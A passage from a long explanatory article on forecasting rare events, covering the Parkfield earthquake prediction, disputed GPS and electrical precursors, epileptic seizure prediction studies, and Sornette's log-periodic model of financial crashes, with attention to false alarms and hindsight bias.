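Even the wider margins assume that the errors follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with five intervals. In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of their margin "extremely limited" and separately estimated a 67% chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993. If earthquakes came at random at the same average rate, the chance would be 31%. The forecast nevertheless became known as a 95% chance of an earthquake before 1993.

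### Instruments and alerts

Two official councils, one national and one Californian, accepted the forecast. The US Geological Survey (USGS) provided a million dollars for instruments, and California matched it. *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994) lists 21 networks for recording possible precursors. Seismometers located every earthquake above magnitude 1. Creepmeters measured slip where the fault reaches the surface, and a laser measured distances of several kilometres across the fault to within a millimetre. Strainmeters in boreholes could detect the rock stretching or shrinking by one part in a billion. Other instruments monitored groundwater and the magnetic field.

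The experiment had five alert levels. At the highest, level A, scientists told California's Office of Emergency Services that there was a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. A single earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more near where the 1966 rupture began was enough to trigger a level A alert. The designers expected one about every 55 months, and about two in three to be false. Acting on such an alert could still be worthwhile for anyone whose protection cost less than 37% of the loss it prevented.

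The first level A alert came on 20 October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 earthquake, and expired three days later without a larger earthquake. By April 1993, there had also been four alerts at level B, 42 at level C and 109 at level D, and the predicted magnitude 6 earthquake had not followed any of them. Fault creep of 5 millimetres in 16 hours, during rain, triggered one of the level B alerts.

Because the instruments ran continuously, they also showed how often supposed precursors occur when no large earthquake follows. The water level in one well changed abruptly several times a year, together with creep on the fault. Elsewhere, after large earthquakes, researchers had reported similar changes as precursors.

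Another apparent precursor was a drop in the rate of small earthquakes at Parkfield from 1986, which two research groups reported. One group interpreted it as a lull before the main earthquake, which they expected around 1990 and no later than March 1992. USGS seismologists later showed that changes in how they calculated magnitudes had produced the apparent lull.

### The window closes

No magnitude 6 earthquake had occurred by the end of 1992, when the forecast period ended. In his 1993 paper *The Parkfield Prediction Fallacy*, the geophysicist James Savage argued that the 95% probability applied only if Bakun and Lindh's model was correct, and that other explanations of the earthquake dates were also plausible. If the model had an even chance of being correct, and earthquakes otherwise occurred at random, the probability of an earthquake by early 1993 would have been 63%, halfway between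 the model's 95% and the 31% expected from random timing. By Bayes' theorem, the absence of an earthquake would then have reduced the probability that the model was correct from 50% to about 7%.

Other estimates varied widely. In October 1993, when the expected earthquake had still not happened, a statistical model fitted to earthquake sequences around the world gave a 30% chance of an earthquake before 1995. The same type of model fitted only to the Parkfield dates gave 15%. Historical research had found two more possible Parkfield earthquakes, in 1877 and 1908, and including them lowered the figure to 9%.

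Ground measurements were no better as a guide to timing. Roeloffs and Langbein describe one estimate in which the 1966 earthquake released about 40 centimetres of slip and the plates moved past each other at 33 millimetres a year. At that rate, the fault would have built up enough strain for another such earthquake in 12 years. By most estimates, it had enough by the early 1990s. A fault needs that much strain to produce such an earthquake, but it can then go years without one.

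### The earthquake of 2004

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, 16.7 years after the central date of the forecast, a delay more than three times the stated margin. The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN) compared it with the forecast on a web page, *Comparison with the forecast*. The earthquake broke the same section of the fault and had about the expected magnitude, but it started at the southeastern end and ran northwest, the opposite direction to the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966. There were no foreshocks, even tiny ones. The alert plan relied heavily on foreshocks near the northwestern end, so it had little chance of giving a warning.

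Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursor in the data from the other instruments either. They concluded that reliable short-term prediction was not yet achievable, and recommended work on better forecasts of where and how strongly the ground will shake. The experiment had produced a false alarm in 1992 and no warning of the 2004 earthquake.

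The instruments could not rule out slow slip completely. The magnitude 4.7 earthquake of 1992 involved about 20 centimetres of slip over a square kilometre at a depth of 10 kilometres. Roeloffs and Langbein calculated that if the same slip had taken two or three days instead of seconds, even the borehole strainmeters would have missed it. A small precursor may therefore have occurred in 2004, but it would have been useless for a warning even on the best-instrumented fault section in the world.

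Researchers still disagree about how much of the forecast was right. Its defenders can point to the earthquake's location and size. CISN accepts that the timing "clearly failed", but adds that the earthquake was not late by current models, which allow for much more irregular intervals between earthquakes. The instruments also recorded a large earthquake at close range in unprecedented detail, one of the experiment's aims.

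Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, considered the forecast too vague to count as a prediction and thought that an earthquake of this general description was reasonably likely by chance. A simple calculation supports the second point. If earthquakes came at random, at an average of one every 21.9 years, the chance of at least one in the 19 years after the forecast was 58%. Jackson and Kagan also objected that the idea of characteristic earthquakes had failed comprehensive tests and rested largely on selected data. On this view, Parkfield attracted attention because its earthquakes happened to look regular, which is another case of choosing examples by their outcome.

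Parkfield was still a sensible place for instruments because magnitude 6 earthquakes were more frequent there than on almost any other well-studied section of fault, even if the intervals between them were irregular.

### Haicheng, Tangshan and the VAN method

Hopes for prediction had been high since February 1975, when Chinese officials warned the city of Haicheng before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake and many people left their houses in time. The most important warning sign was a burst of foreshocks. In July 1976, an earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 destroyed Tangshan, some 400 km away, and killed more than 240,000 people by the official count. The Tangshan earthquake had no comparable foreshocks, and the authorities gave no warning.

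Foreshocks are also hard to recognise in advance. They precede about 35% of southern Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, according to a study cited by Roeloffs and Langbein. But only about one in twenty Californian earthquakes is followed by a larger one nearby within a few days, and a foreshock looks like any other earthquake until the larger one occurs.

The VAN method is named after the Greek researchers Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos. From the early 1980s, they measured voltages between electrodes in the ground and interpreted certain brief changes as precursors. They sent out predictions before the earthquakes, which made their method easier to test than most. But they counted a prediction as correct if an earthquake came within about 100 km of the predicted location and 0.7 units of the predicted magnitude, and Greece has so many earthquakes that some will meet these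 criteria by chance. The geophysicists Francesco Mulargia and Paolo Gasperini concluded in 1992 that chance could explain the successes. They also found that VAN predictions tended to come after large earthquakes. Supporters disputed the statistics, but the method has never become an accepted way of predicting earthquakes.

Electrical signals have many everyday causes. *Assessment of a claimed ultra-low frequency electromagnetic (ULFEM) earthquake precursor* examined magnetic pulses that had supposedly become more frequent before a Californian earthquake. Records from other stations did not show the increase, and the pulses were most common when people are most active, so human activity was the likely source.

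### Two hours of slip in GPS records

The current dispute began in 2023, when the geophysicists Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults seem to start slipping about two hours before large earthquakes. Such slip would be far too small to detect at a single GPS station, so they combined 3,026 records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more.

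For every station, they calculated the direction and distance it should move if the fault began to slip where the earthquake later started. They multiplied this expected movement g by the part of the observed movement u that pointed the same way, gave noisy stations less weight, and added up the results:

S(t) = sum of (u · g)/σ²

Here σ is the noise at the station. S rises if the faults are slipping, but if the stations move at random, positive and negative terms mostly cancel. S fluctuated around zero for almost two days, then climbed in the last two hours. A similar climb appeared at only 0.03% of 100,000 random times.

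Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard reanalysed the data within days. They suspected that the signal came from noise shared by all the stations in a region, caused for example by errors in the satellites' calculated orbits. Adding up data from hundreds of neighbouring stations does not cancel such noise. The signal disappeared when they removed it.

Bletery and Nocquet (2024) confirmed this in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* For the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they averaged the records from stations more than 200 km away and subtracted that average from every station's record. The signal disappeared. When they used the average alone in place of the real records, a similar signal appeared.

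They argued in defence that distant stations also move a little when a fault slips, so subtracting the stations' average movement could remove real slip. When they added an artificial precursor to real noise, the filter removed it, but this result depended on which stretch of noise they used. They found that the filter generally made the artificial signal easier to see.

Bletery and Nocquet also tested whether the signal matched the earthquakes that followed. It was strongest when they assumed the correct starting points and nearly the correct direction of slip. However, when they shuffled the expected movements among the stations for each earthquake, 6.5% of the shuffled versions produced a signal at least as strong. This is much weaker evidence than the 0.03% result, and they accept that shared noise may account for a significant part of the signal. Removing the three most heavily weighted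 earthquakes also weakened the signal considerably.

Bletery and Nocquet withdrew one claim from their original paper, that a regular oscillation before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan might be a precursor. A separate study of ground tilt found no slow slip before that earthquake, but it could not have detected slip below the equivalent of magnitude 6.4. That finding does not conflict with the average precursor Bletery and Nocquet propose, which is equivalent to magnitude 6.3.

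When they added more recent earthquakes, for a total of 109, the last two hours stood out more clearly from the earlier fluctuations. But the steady climb at the end, their second measure of the signal, became much shorter, and they now consider that measure less suitable. The 0.03% figure is based on both measures, and it rises to 0.3% without the second.

In *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found another way a false signal can arise. They applied the same method to 24 stations near the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Turkey and Syria in February 2023. They saw a signal of accelerating slip for several hours beforehand, strongest at the point where the earthquake began. The signal was larger than at any of 192 random times, and it remained after they removed shared noise.

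But the earthquake came 77 minutes after midnight Universal Time, and the usual processing handles each day separately, which can leave a jump at midnight. When Wang and colleagues processed the two days before the earthquake continuously, the signal vanished. This shows that an artefact can pass nearly all the tests Bletery and Nocquet use in their defence. Midnight jumps do not explain the result for all 90 earthquakes, however, because most of them did not happen just after midnight.

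Shared noise can also cause errors in studies of known slow slip. *Seismic swarms unveil the mechanisms driving shallow slow slip dynamics* (2024), a study from northern Chile, reports that it would have overestimated one slow-slip event without correcting for noise common to distant stations.

Even a real two-hour precursor would not yet allow predictions. Bletery and Nocquet had to know where each earthquake would start and which way the fault would slip before they could calculate the expected movements. Predicting rare events also requires an extremely low false-alarm rate. Suppose a region has a magnitude 7 earthquake every 50 years, and a signal always precedes it but also appears by chance in 0.3% of two-hour periods. Fifty years contain about 219,000 such periods, so the signal would produce roughly 660 false alarms for each correct one.

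### Newer claims

Most new claims of earthquake precursors are still retrospective. *Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) reports unusual patterns in background seismic noise days before five large earthquakes, similar to those seen before slip in the laboratory. The researchers do not claim to have a signal ready for operational use. How often the patterns appear without an earthquake following cannot be determined from five known earthquakes.

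*Advance identification of where the 2026 Kumamoto earthquake would begin* (2026) discusses forecasting an earthquake's location. In most regions, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Where larger earthquakes are relatively more common than this, the rock may be under high stress. An earlier study had identified such an area before the magnitude 7.1 earthquake at Kumamoto in Japan, and much of the largest slip crossed it. The unusually high proportion of larger earthquakes was present in data from 2019 until just before the earthquake, so it did not indicate the date. To judge the method, researchers would also need to count similar areas that did not rupture.

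### Forecasts that work

Seismologists can forecast aftershocks well, because their numbers fall in a regular way. The Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori described the pattern in 1894, and the modern version of the formula is

aftershocks per day = K/(t + c)^p

where t is the number of days since the main earthquake, c is a small constant and p is usually close to 1. Ten days after the earthquake, aftershocks are about a tenth as frequent as after one day. K differs between earthquakes, so forecasters start with a typical value and adjust it as aftershocks arrive.

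Aftershocks usually become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so forecasters can estimate the risk of a damaging aftershock from the expected number of smaller ones. If they expect ten aftershocks of magnitude 4 or more in the coming week, they should expect about one of magnitude 5 or more and 0.1 of magnitude 6 or more. The chance of at least one of magnitude 6 or more is then 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 10%. The USGS publishes such probabilities after significant earthquakes in the United States. They help engineers decide when to enter damaged buildings, but they can't be used to predict the day of the next large aftershock.

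Researchers can also compare such forecasts fairly. For a test in California, they submitted forecasts before the start of 2006. Each forecast divided the state into small cells and gave the expected number of earthquakes of about magnitude 5 or more in each cell over the next five years. The organisers fixed the scoring rules in advance. A forecast scored well for giving a high probability to the earthquakes that happened and lost points for expecting earthquakes where none occurred.

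Thirty-one earthquakes occurred in the test region. The best forecast came from Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, two of whom had criticised the Parkfield prediction. They assumed that larger earthquakes are most likely where small ones have been frequent, kept the rates constant for all five years and used no precursors. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability has since run similar tests in Japan, Italy, New Zealand and elsewhere.

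## Epileptic seizure prediction

Epilepsy is a brain disorder that causes repeated seizures. It affects almost 1% of people, and drugs fail to control it in about 30% of them, according to the review *Seizure prediction* (Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, 2018). Many patients find the unpredictability of seizures especially hard to live with. A few minutes' warning would give someone time to get off a staircase or out of a swimming pool, and could trigger a fast-acting drug or electrical stimulation to stop the seizure. Seizures are easier to study than large earthquakes because a single patient may have dozens of seizures a year.

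Researchers usually look for a warning in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Most studies use electrodes inside the skull, which surgeons implant to find out where a patient's seizures start. A computer calculates some measure of the recording in a sliding window and gives an alarm when it crosses a threshold. This works only if the measure changes minutes or hours before a seizure but rarely at other times.

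Some seizures may not be preceded by any detectable change in the EEG. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, describe two possible routes into a seizure. An abrupt transition would leave nothing to detect beforehand, while a gradual one might be detectable. They consider gradual transitions more likely in focal epilepsy, where seizures start in one part of the brain. Most research on prediction concerns patients with focal epilepsy.

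### Signals that become less complex

In 1998, Klaus Lehnertz and Christian Elger of the University of Bonn reported that brain signals become less complex up to several minutes before a seizure (Physics World's *Complexity holds the key to predicting epileptic seizures* covered the finding that June). Their measure was based on the correlation dimension. To calculate it, an analyst takes several successive EEG readings as the coordinates of one point, then moves along the recording to get the next point, and so on. C(r) is the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than a distance r. For small r, it grows roughly as

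C(r) ∝ r^D

where D is the correlation dimension. If the points lie along a line, doubling r doubles the number of neighbours, so D is 1. If they fill a surface, the number quadruples and D is 2. A regular oscillation gives a low value and irregular activity a high one. Real EEG data rarely follow the formula cleanly, so Lehnertz and Elger used an approximate version.

The study covered 16 seizures in 16 patients. The measure fell before 94% of the seizures, on average 11.5 minutes ahead, with no false predictions. However, the study had at most 34.7 hours of control recordings from times without seizures. A method that gives two false alarms a day would have about a 5% chance of giving none in 34.7 hours.

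The prediction rule also made false alarms impossible in the control recordings, because a drop counted as a warning only if it was longer and deeper than any drop in those recordings. Longer control recordings are likely to contain more extreme drops, which makes the rule harder to satisfy. The table shows how the sensitivity changed. The second row gives results from a larger study by Lehnertz's group, and the third gives results from applying the original rule to the data of Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues (2004), in *Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods*.

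| Study | Seizures | Control recordings | Seizures predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehnertz and Elger, 1998 | 16 | At most 35 hours | 94% |
| Lehnertz's group, 2001 | 95 | At least 115 hours | 47% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 88 | 509 hours | 1% |

Other early claims had even less evidence behind them. Maiwald and colleagues list 14 studies published from 1998 to 2003, most of which reported sensitivities above 80%. Seven of the 14 had no control recordings, so nobody could calculate how often their methods gave false alarms.

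### What random alarms would catch

Maiwald and colleagues compared three methods on 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients. They adjusted each method's thresholds for each patient until it produced a fixed number of false alarms, then counted how many seizures it predicted. An alarm was correct if a seizure followed between five seconds and 30 minutes later.

Even random alarms will precede some seizures. Suppose that a predictor gives alarms at random at a rate F, and that an alarm is correct if a seizure follows within a window of length W. It catches a seizure if at least one alarm falls in the window before it. Divide that window into short intervals of length I. The chance of an alarm in any one interval is FI, so the chance of no alarm in all W/I intervals is

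(1 − FI)^(W/I)

which approaches exp(−FW) as the intervals get shorter. A random predictor therefore catches a share of seizures equal to

1 − exp(−FW)

Random alarms averaging one an hour, each with a 50-minute prediction window, would catch 1 − exp(−0.83), or 57%, of seizures by chance. Alarms at regular one-hour intervals would catch 83%, because their windows never overlap. A predictor may therefore reach a high sensitivity without using any information about the brain.

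The next table uses the formula with the 30-minute window to compare the three methods with random alarms. The similarity index compares current brain activity with a five-minute sample from a quiet period, and accumulated energy is based on the average squared voltage. The higher false-alarm rate, 3.6 a day, equals the average number of seizures patients have on their worst day of hospital monitoring.

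| Method | Seizures caught at 1 false alarm a day | Seizures caught at 3.6 false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity index | 21% | 42% |
| Accumulated energy | 18% | 31% |
| Correlation dimension | 13% | 30% |
| Random alarms | 2% | 7% |

All three methods beat chance, but none was good enough to use with patients. In ordinary life, people whose epilepsy resists drugs have about three seizures a month on average. With one false alarm a day, the similarity index would give them roughly 50 alarms every seven weeks, of which about one would correctly predict a seizure.

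Andrzejak and colleagues list eight papers from 2003 to 2005, including the one by Maiwald and colleagues and two led by Harrison, in which more rigorous tests showed performance far too low for clinical use. Florian Mormann and colleagues concluded in a 2007 review that the literature was not enough to determine whether algorithms could predict seizures prospectively. They also found fundamental flaws in the methods behind earlier claims of above-chance prediction, as Kuhlmann and colleagues recount.

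### Shuffling the seizure times

Beating the random-alarm formula is weaker evidence of predictive skill than it seems. The formula assumes that alarms come independently and at a constant average rate. Andrzejak and colleagues point out that a predictor can beat it merely by violating one of these assumptions.

For example, suppose all of a patient's seizures occur during the eight hours of night, and a measure of sleep triggers 3.6 random alarms a day, all at night. The average rate over the day is 0.15 an hour, for which the formula gives a sensitivity of 7%. But the rate at night is 0.45 an hour, so the alarms catch 1 − exp(−0.225), or 20%, of the seizures, even though the predictor detects only that the patient is asleep.

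Seizure-time surrogates avoid some of these assumptions. The analyst shuffles the intervals between seizures to create artificial seizure times, then recalculates the method's performance for comparison. Shuffling preserves the number of seizures and the lengths of the intervals, and it leaves the EEG measure and the pattern of alarms unchanged.

Shuffling the intervals between seizures requires enough seizures. Three seizures give three intervals, counting the one from the start of the recording to the first seizure, and these can be put in only five other orders. Shuffling also breaks any link between seizures and the time of day, so the sleep-triggered alarms in the example could still pass the test. Kuhlmann and colleagues note that researchers can instead adjust a random predictor to a patient's daily pattern of seizures. Andrzejak and colleagues propose shuffling the alarms instead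 of the seizures, which can preserve other patterns, such as a change in the alarm rate after each seizure.

### No slowing in the last hours

*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) used variance and autocorrelation to test directly for critical slowing down, which the complexity measures of the 1990s had not done. Lehnertz, whose 1998 paper had made one of the most optimistic claims, was now testing another proposed warning signal with much stricter methods.

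The team used 2,056 hours of recordings from 28 patients, who had 105 seizures in that time. They calculated both indicators in windows of about 20 seconds at 1,647 sites in the brain. They compared the last four hours before seizures with the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after each seizure began. They repeated this for the last two hours, one hour and half hour. They counted the difference at a site as significant if it exceeded the largest difference from 19 sets of shuffled seizure times, which should happen by chance at about one site in 20.

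Autocorrelation passed this test at 235 sites and variance at 190, compared with about 82 expected by chance. Neighbouring sites record similar activity, so the excess is less striking than it looks. At most of these sites, the indicators were lower before seizures, which would mean faster recovery rather than slowing. In the regions where seizures started, autocorrelation passed at 48 sites but pointed to slowing at only 22. After further checks, two or three patients still showed signs of slowing, at 1 to 2% of their sites.

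Both indicators also rose and fell strongly over about 24 hours, and similar changes occurred far from any seizure. Wilkat and colleagues suggest that the sleep-wake cycle may hide a real signal. They also suggest that seizures may be noise-induced or rate-induced, in which case there may be no slowing to find.

### Slowing over days

A year later, Maturana, Meisel and colleagues (2020) reported the opposite in *Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility*. They analyzed recordings of 2,871 seizures from 14 patients who had worn an implanted recorder at home for more than 500 days on average. Every two minutes, they calculated the variance and autocorrelation of one second of EEG. They then used a two-day moving average to separate each indicator into a slow part and a fast part.

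The slow part rose and fell over about ten days on average, and the fast part over a day or less. In most patients, seizures tended to occur while the indicators were rising, but in four, most occurred while the indicators were falling.

Maturana and colleagues reconcile their result with the earlier ones by saying that the warning signals fluctuate over hours and days, while the earlier studies covered only seconds to minutes. This understates the work of Wilkat and colleagues, who tested periods of up to four hours. But even at its steepest, a ten-day wave rises by only about 5% of its full range in four hours. The hospital recordings also averaged only about three days per patient, too short to show such a cycle.

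Wilkat and colleagues also mainly compared the level of each indicator before seizures with its level at other times. Halfway through the rise of a cycle, the level is average, so if seizures cluster there, the position in the cycle gives warning but the level does not. They checked the rate of change too, but the slow rise of a ten-day cycle would be hard to detect in 20-second windows. The two studies are therefore compatible. Variance and autocorrelation do not reliably rise in the last hours before a seizure, but their slow cycles can indicate when seizures are more likely.

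The cycles do not prove that the brain is approaching a bifurcation. Anything that follows the same timetable as the seizures, such as a hormone or a medication schedule, would have a similar relationship to them. Maturana and colleagues accept that the cycles might not be directly linked to epilepsy, since a daily rhythm would exist without it. If slower recovery caused the seizures, they should be most common near the peak of the cycle, where recovery is slowest, and not on the way up. But the moving average delays the slow signal by about a day, so the true peak may have been closer to the seizures than it appeared. The four patients with seizures on the falling side are harder to explain. Maturana and colleagues suggest that in these patients the daily cycle may control whether a separate seizure state exists.

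They also report signs of a critical transition close to the start of seizures in 13 of the 14 patients. However, they compared the peak in autocorrelation during a seizure with a baseline five minutes before it. Such a peak may help explain how seizures begin, but it comes too late to be a warning.

### The implanted-device trial

The home recordings came from Mark Cook and colleagues' trial of a seizure advisory system, published in 2013. Surgeons placed electrodes on the brain and connected them to a transmitter in the chest. The transmitter sent the EEG to a hand-held unit, where lights showed whether the chance of a seizure was high, moderate or low.

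Fifteen people received the implant. The researchers first recorded seizures to develop a separate algorithm for each person, and were able to do so for nine. These algorithms then ran in real time for four months, so the test was prospective.

| Participants | Seizures that came during a high-risk warning | Time under a high-risk warning |
|---|---|---|
| One person, 13 seizures | 86% | 27% |
| One person, 3 seizures | 100% | 31% |
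| One person, 3 seizures | 100% | 3% |
| The other six | 54 to 71% | 15 to 41% |

Kuhlmann and colleagues report that the predictions were better than chance for all nine people and excellent for the first three in the table. Two of those three had only three seizures each. One of the two was under warning 31% of the time, so the chance that all three seizures would fall under a warning is 0.31³, or 3%. The other was under warning 3% of the time, which makes the chance about 1 in 37,000. Both calculations assume that the seizures are independent, and seizures that come in clusters are not. For the other six people, the warnings were informative but missed 29% to 46% of seizures.

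The trial showed that prediction is possible for some people, which two decades of retrospective studies had failed to settle. Eight years later it was still the only human trial of its kind, according to Müller, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Coherent False Seizure Prediction in Epilepsy, Coincidence or Providence?*

The recordings were also used in public contests. Two earlier contests, in 2007 and 2009, used hospital data; fewer than ten teams took part and none beat chance. Two larger ones in 2014 and 2016 attracted more than 1,200 participants and used mostly long recordings from people and dogs. The best entries reached AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81. With so many entries, some will do well by luck, though the 2014 winner's performance fell by only 8% on a much larger data set. The contestants classified separate ten-minute clips, which is easier to organise than a test on continuous recordings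 but less like real use.

Long recordings also matter because forecasting algorithms trained on hospital recordings may not suit people who are at home and taking their medication. An opinion article on Doximity, a network for doctors, criticizes the fact that much of the training data comes from hospital units where doctors withdraw medication to capture seizures.

### From predicting seizures to forecasting risk

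Baud, Proix and colleagues, in *Seizure forecasting*, credit the field's recent progress to long-term recording devices and the discovery of cycles in the timing of seizures. Because of these cycles, many researchers now try to estimate how likely a seizure is in the next hour or day, instead of announcing that one is coming within the next half hour.

Maturana and colleagues built a seizure forecast that combined the cycles in variance and autocorrelation with those in the rate of spikes, brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures. After a patient's first ten seizures, the algorithm assigned a risk level every two minutes and updated its estimates after each new seizure. On average, 77% of seizures came during high-risk periods, which took up 9% of the time. In the original trial, the figures were 58% and 25%.

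The comparison somewhat favors the newer method. The trial used only part of the same data and defined its high-risk periods differently. The new forecast also ran on existing recordings, so the researchers could have known how a design choice affected the results. The evaluation counted only the risk level two to four minutes before each seizure, which leaves little time to act if the warning has just started. In some patients, autocorrelation stayed high for hours or days after the first seizure in a cluster, so the forecast may have predicted later seizures partly because of the first one.

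Longer warnings also seem possible. In people with implanted neurostimulators, forecasts based mainly on multi-day cycles have performed better than chance up to three days ahead, again on existing recordings. Someone could use such a forecast to postpone a long drive, but it would not be precise enough for them to sit down just before a seizure.

The neurologist Michael Privitera argued in a report by MDedge that if seizure risk really rises and falls over days, some alarms that look false may have been justified. A system that correctly detects a rise in risk is not wrong just because no seizure follows.

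Müller and colleagues compared two very different seizure prediction algorithms in eight people and four dogs. One used standard EEG measures chosen by researchers, and the other was a neural network that worked from the raw recording. Each algorithm beat chance in nine of the 12 subjects, and their errors tended to coincide. In one patient, both gave false alarms from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the same day. Müller and colleagues concluded that many false alarms reflect real changes in the brain, perhaps periods of high risk that happened to end without a seizure.

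Because the two algorithms agreed, the false alarms are unlikely to have been random errors by one of them. But both were trained on the same recordings, so they could have learned to respond to the same harmless change. The shared false alarms followed a clear daily rhythm in one patient but had no obvious cycle in most of the others.

If every false alarm counts as a period of raised risk, a forecast is impossible to refute, as with the warnings that students would drop out. Numerical probabilities avoid this problem. If a forecaster gives 100 separate hours a 10% risk, about ten of them should contain a seizure. If only two do, the forecaster has overestimated the risk, whatever was happening in the patient's brain during the other 98.

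## Financial crashes and warnings that change the market

A financial forecaster may try to predict the date of a crash, recognise a bubble (a price rise well beyond what an asset's future earnings justify), or estimate the risk of a banking crisis over the next few years. Skill at one of these tasks is weak evidence of skill at the others. A forecaster can correctly recognise a bubble but predict its end two years too early, and the stock-market crash of 1987 did not cause a general banking crisis.

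### The log-periodic model

The best-known method for predicting dates comes from the physicist Didier Sornette, who has developed it with various colleagues since 1996. They assume that traders imitate one another more and more strongly as a bubble grows, until a small disturbance can make most of them sell at once. The risk of a crash rises in the meantime, and investors will hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them. The price therefore has to accelerate:

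ln P = A + B(T − t)^β · [1 + C cos(ω ln(T − t) + φ)]

P is the price and t is the time. The table defines the seven parameters and lists the ranges that *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) takes from earlier studies of crashes.

| Parameter | Meaning | Usual range before crashes |
|---|---|---|
| T | Most likely end of the bubble | |
| A | Logarithm of the price if the bubble lasts until T | |
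| B | Size of the accelerating rise (negative) | |
| β | How sharply growth accelerates | 0.15 to 0.51 |
| C | Relative size of the oscillations | |
| ω | How quickly the oscillations get shorter | 4.8 to 7.9 |
| φ | Timing of the oscillations | |

With β = 0.33, the underlying growth rate increases by about 60% each time the remaining time halves. With ω = 6.36, each oscillation is about 37% as long as the one before, so a peak 270 days before T would be followed by peaks about 100, 37 and 14 days before T. An analyst who finds this pattern in a price record can extrapolate it to estimate T.

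### Why a good fit can mislead

A curve with seven adjustable parameters can fit many different price records, and quite different curves may fit the same record almost equally well. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* compares three curves for the Hong Kong crash of November 1980. Their typical errors were 35.0, 35.6 and 37.0 points, when the index stood at 1,655. They predicted that the bubble would end in 52, 26 and 3 days respectively, but the index had just peaked. Only the curve with the largest error had the parameters β and ω in their usual ranges, and it was the one Sornette and Anders Johansen had published.

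The choice of curve therefore depends heavily on the ranges, which came from fits to past crashes. The study checked them against 11 crashes in Hong Kong from 1970 to 2008, counting a crash when the index fell at least 25% from a peak within 60 trading days. The best-fitting curve had both parameters in range for seven of the 11, but researchers had already used eight of these crashes to set the ranges. Of the other three, in 1981, 2000 and 2007, only the 2007 crash had both parameters in range, and its predicted date was right.

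Hindsight also affected the data. For four of the eight earlier crashes, Sornette and Johansen had moved the start of the bubble forward by between two months and three years. Their published curves also contradicted the theory. The risk of a crash cannot be negative, so the expected price should never fall during a bubble, but 18 of the 30 curves fell at some points. Sornette later added the requirement that the expected price never fall. When two other researchers applied this requirement to the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000, the model gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 three-year windows that were followed by a crash within a year.

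These figures cover only periods before crashes, so they leave out false alarms. *On the nature of the stock market*, an independent trial, found too many false alarms and concluded that the model's predictive advantage was limited, partly because the fitting procedure often settled on the wrong curve.

In *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001), Sornette and Johansen defended the model, partly by testing it on 20 years of Hong Kong data that they had not used to develop it. Critics also objected to how its predictions were scored. Laloux wrote in *Reply to Johansen's comment* that the crash of November 1997 came before the predicted date and that a 1995 decline in Japanese government bonds was smooth. Johansen argued that the decline was large enough to count as a crash.

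### Forecasts sealed in advance

Sornette's group answered the charge of hindsight with a prospective test. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009), they published a digital fingerprint of each forecast, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the document. They promised to report every result and released the forecasts themselves about six months later. The first round covered four assets.

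| Asset | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | Rise ended in a plateau, with a later fall of 11% | Success |
| Gold | Fell 13% in 68 days | Success |
| European corporate bonds | Growth slowed from 20% to 9% a year | Bubble had ended one to two months before the forecast |
| Cotton | Fell 12%, then recovered | Partial success or failure |

None of these was a crash in the ordinary sense. For a price that moves at random with a volatility of 20% a year, the largest fall in a six-month period is around 15% on average, so falls of 11 to 13% are unremarkable. The group had said it expected mostly moderate bubbles, and it counted a levelling-off as the end of a bubble, but it had not defined success beforehand. The gold forecast was also hard to get wrong, because its 90% window ran from October 2009 to September 2010, four months past the scoring date.

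In a larger round in November 2010, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky identified 27 bubbles and forecast end dates for 25 (*The Financial Bubble Experiment*, 2010). They later scored each forecast as 1, 0 or −1 and called the scores "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 dates got the best score, five got the middle score and three got the worst.

These successes were not independent, because most came from what was probably one market-wide event. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last data point. The forecasts for Starbucks and United Rentals, two shares unaffected by it, both got the worst score. The group deserves some credit for sealing its forecasts just before the correction, but one event is weak evidence of a reliable method. The study also lacked a comparison group of assets without a log-periodic pattern.

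Researchers still use the model, often on past bubbles. *Universal Dynamics of Financial Bubbles in Isolated Markets* (2025) fitted it to prices before the Tehran crash of 2020 and estimated a crash date close to the real one, with an uncertainty of several weeks. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) adds investor sentiment and media attention to the model.

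### Slowing down in stock prices

If crashes are bifurcations, prices should also recover more slowly from disturbances before a crash. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down*, Vishwesha Guttal and colleagues looked for this slowing in daily prices from five markets. They studied the Dow Jones before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, the S&P 500 and NASDAQ before the last three of these, and the main German and British indices before the last two. For each crash, they used the 1,000 trading days up to the market's peak, so that the crash itself could not create a trend.

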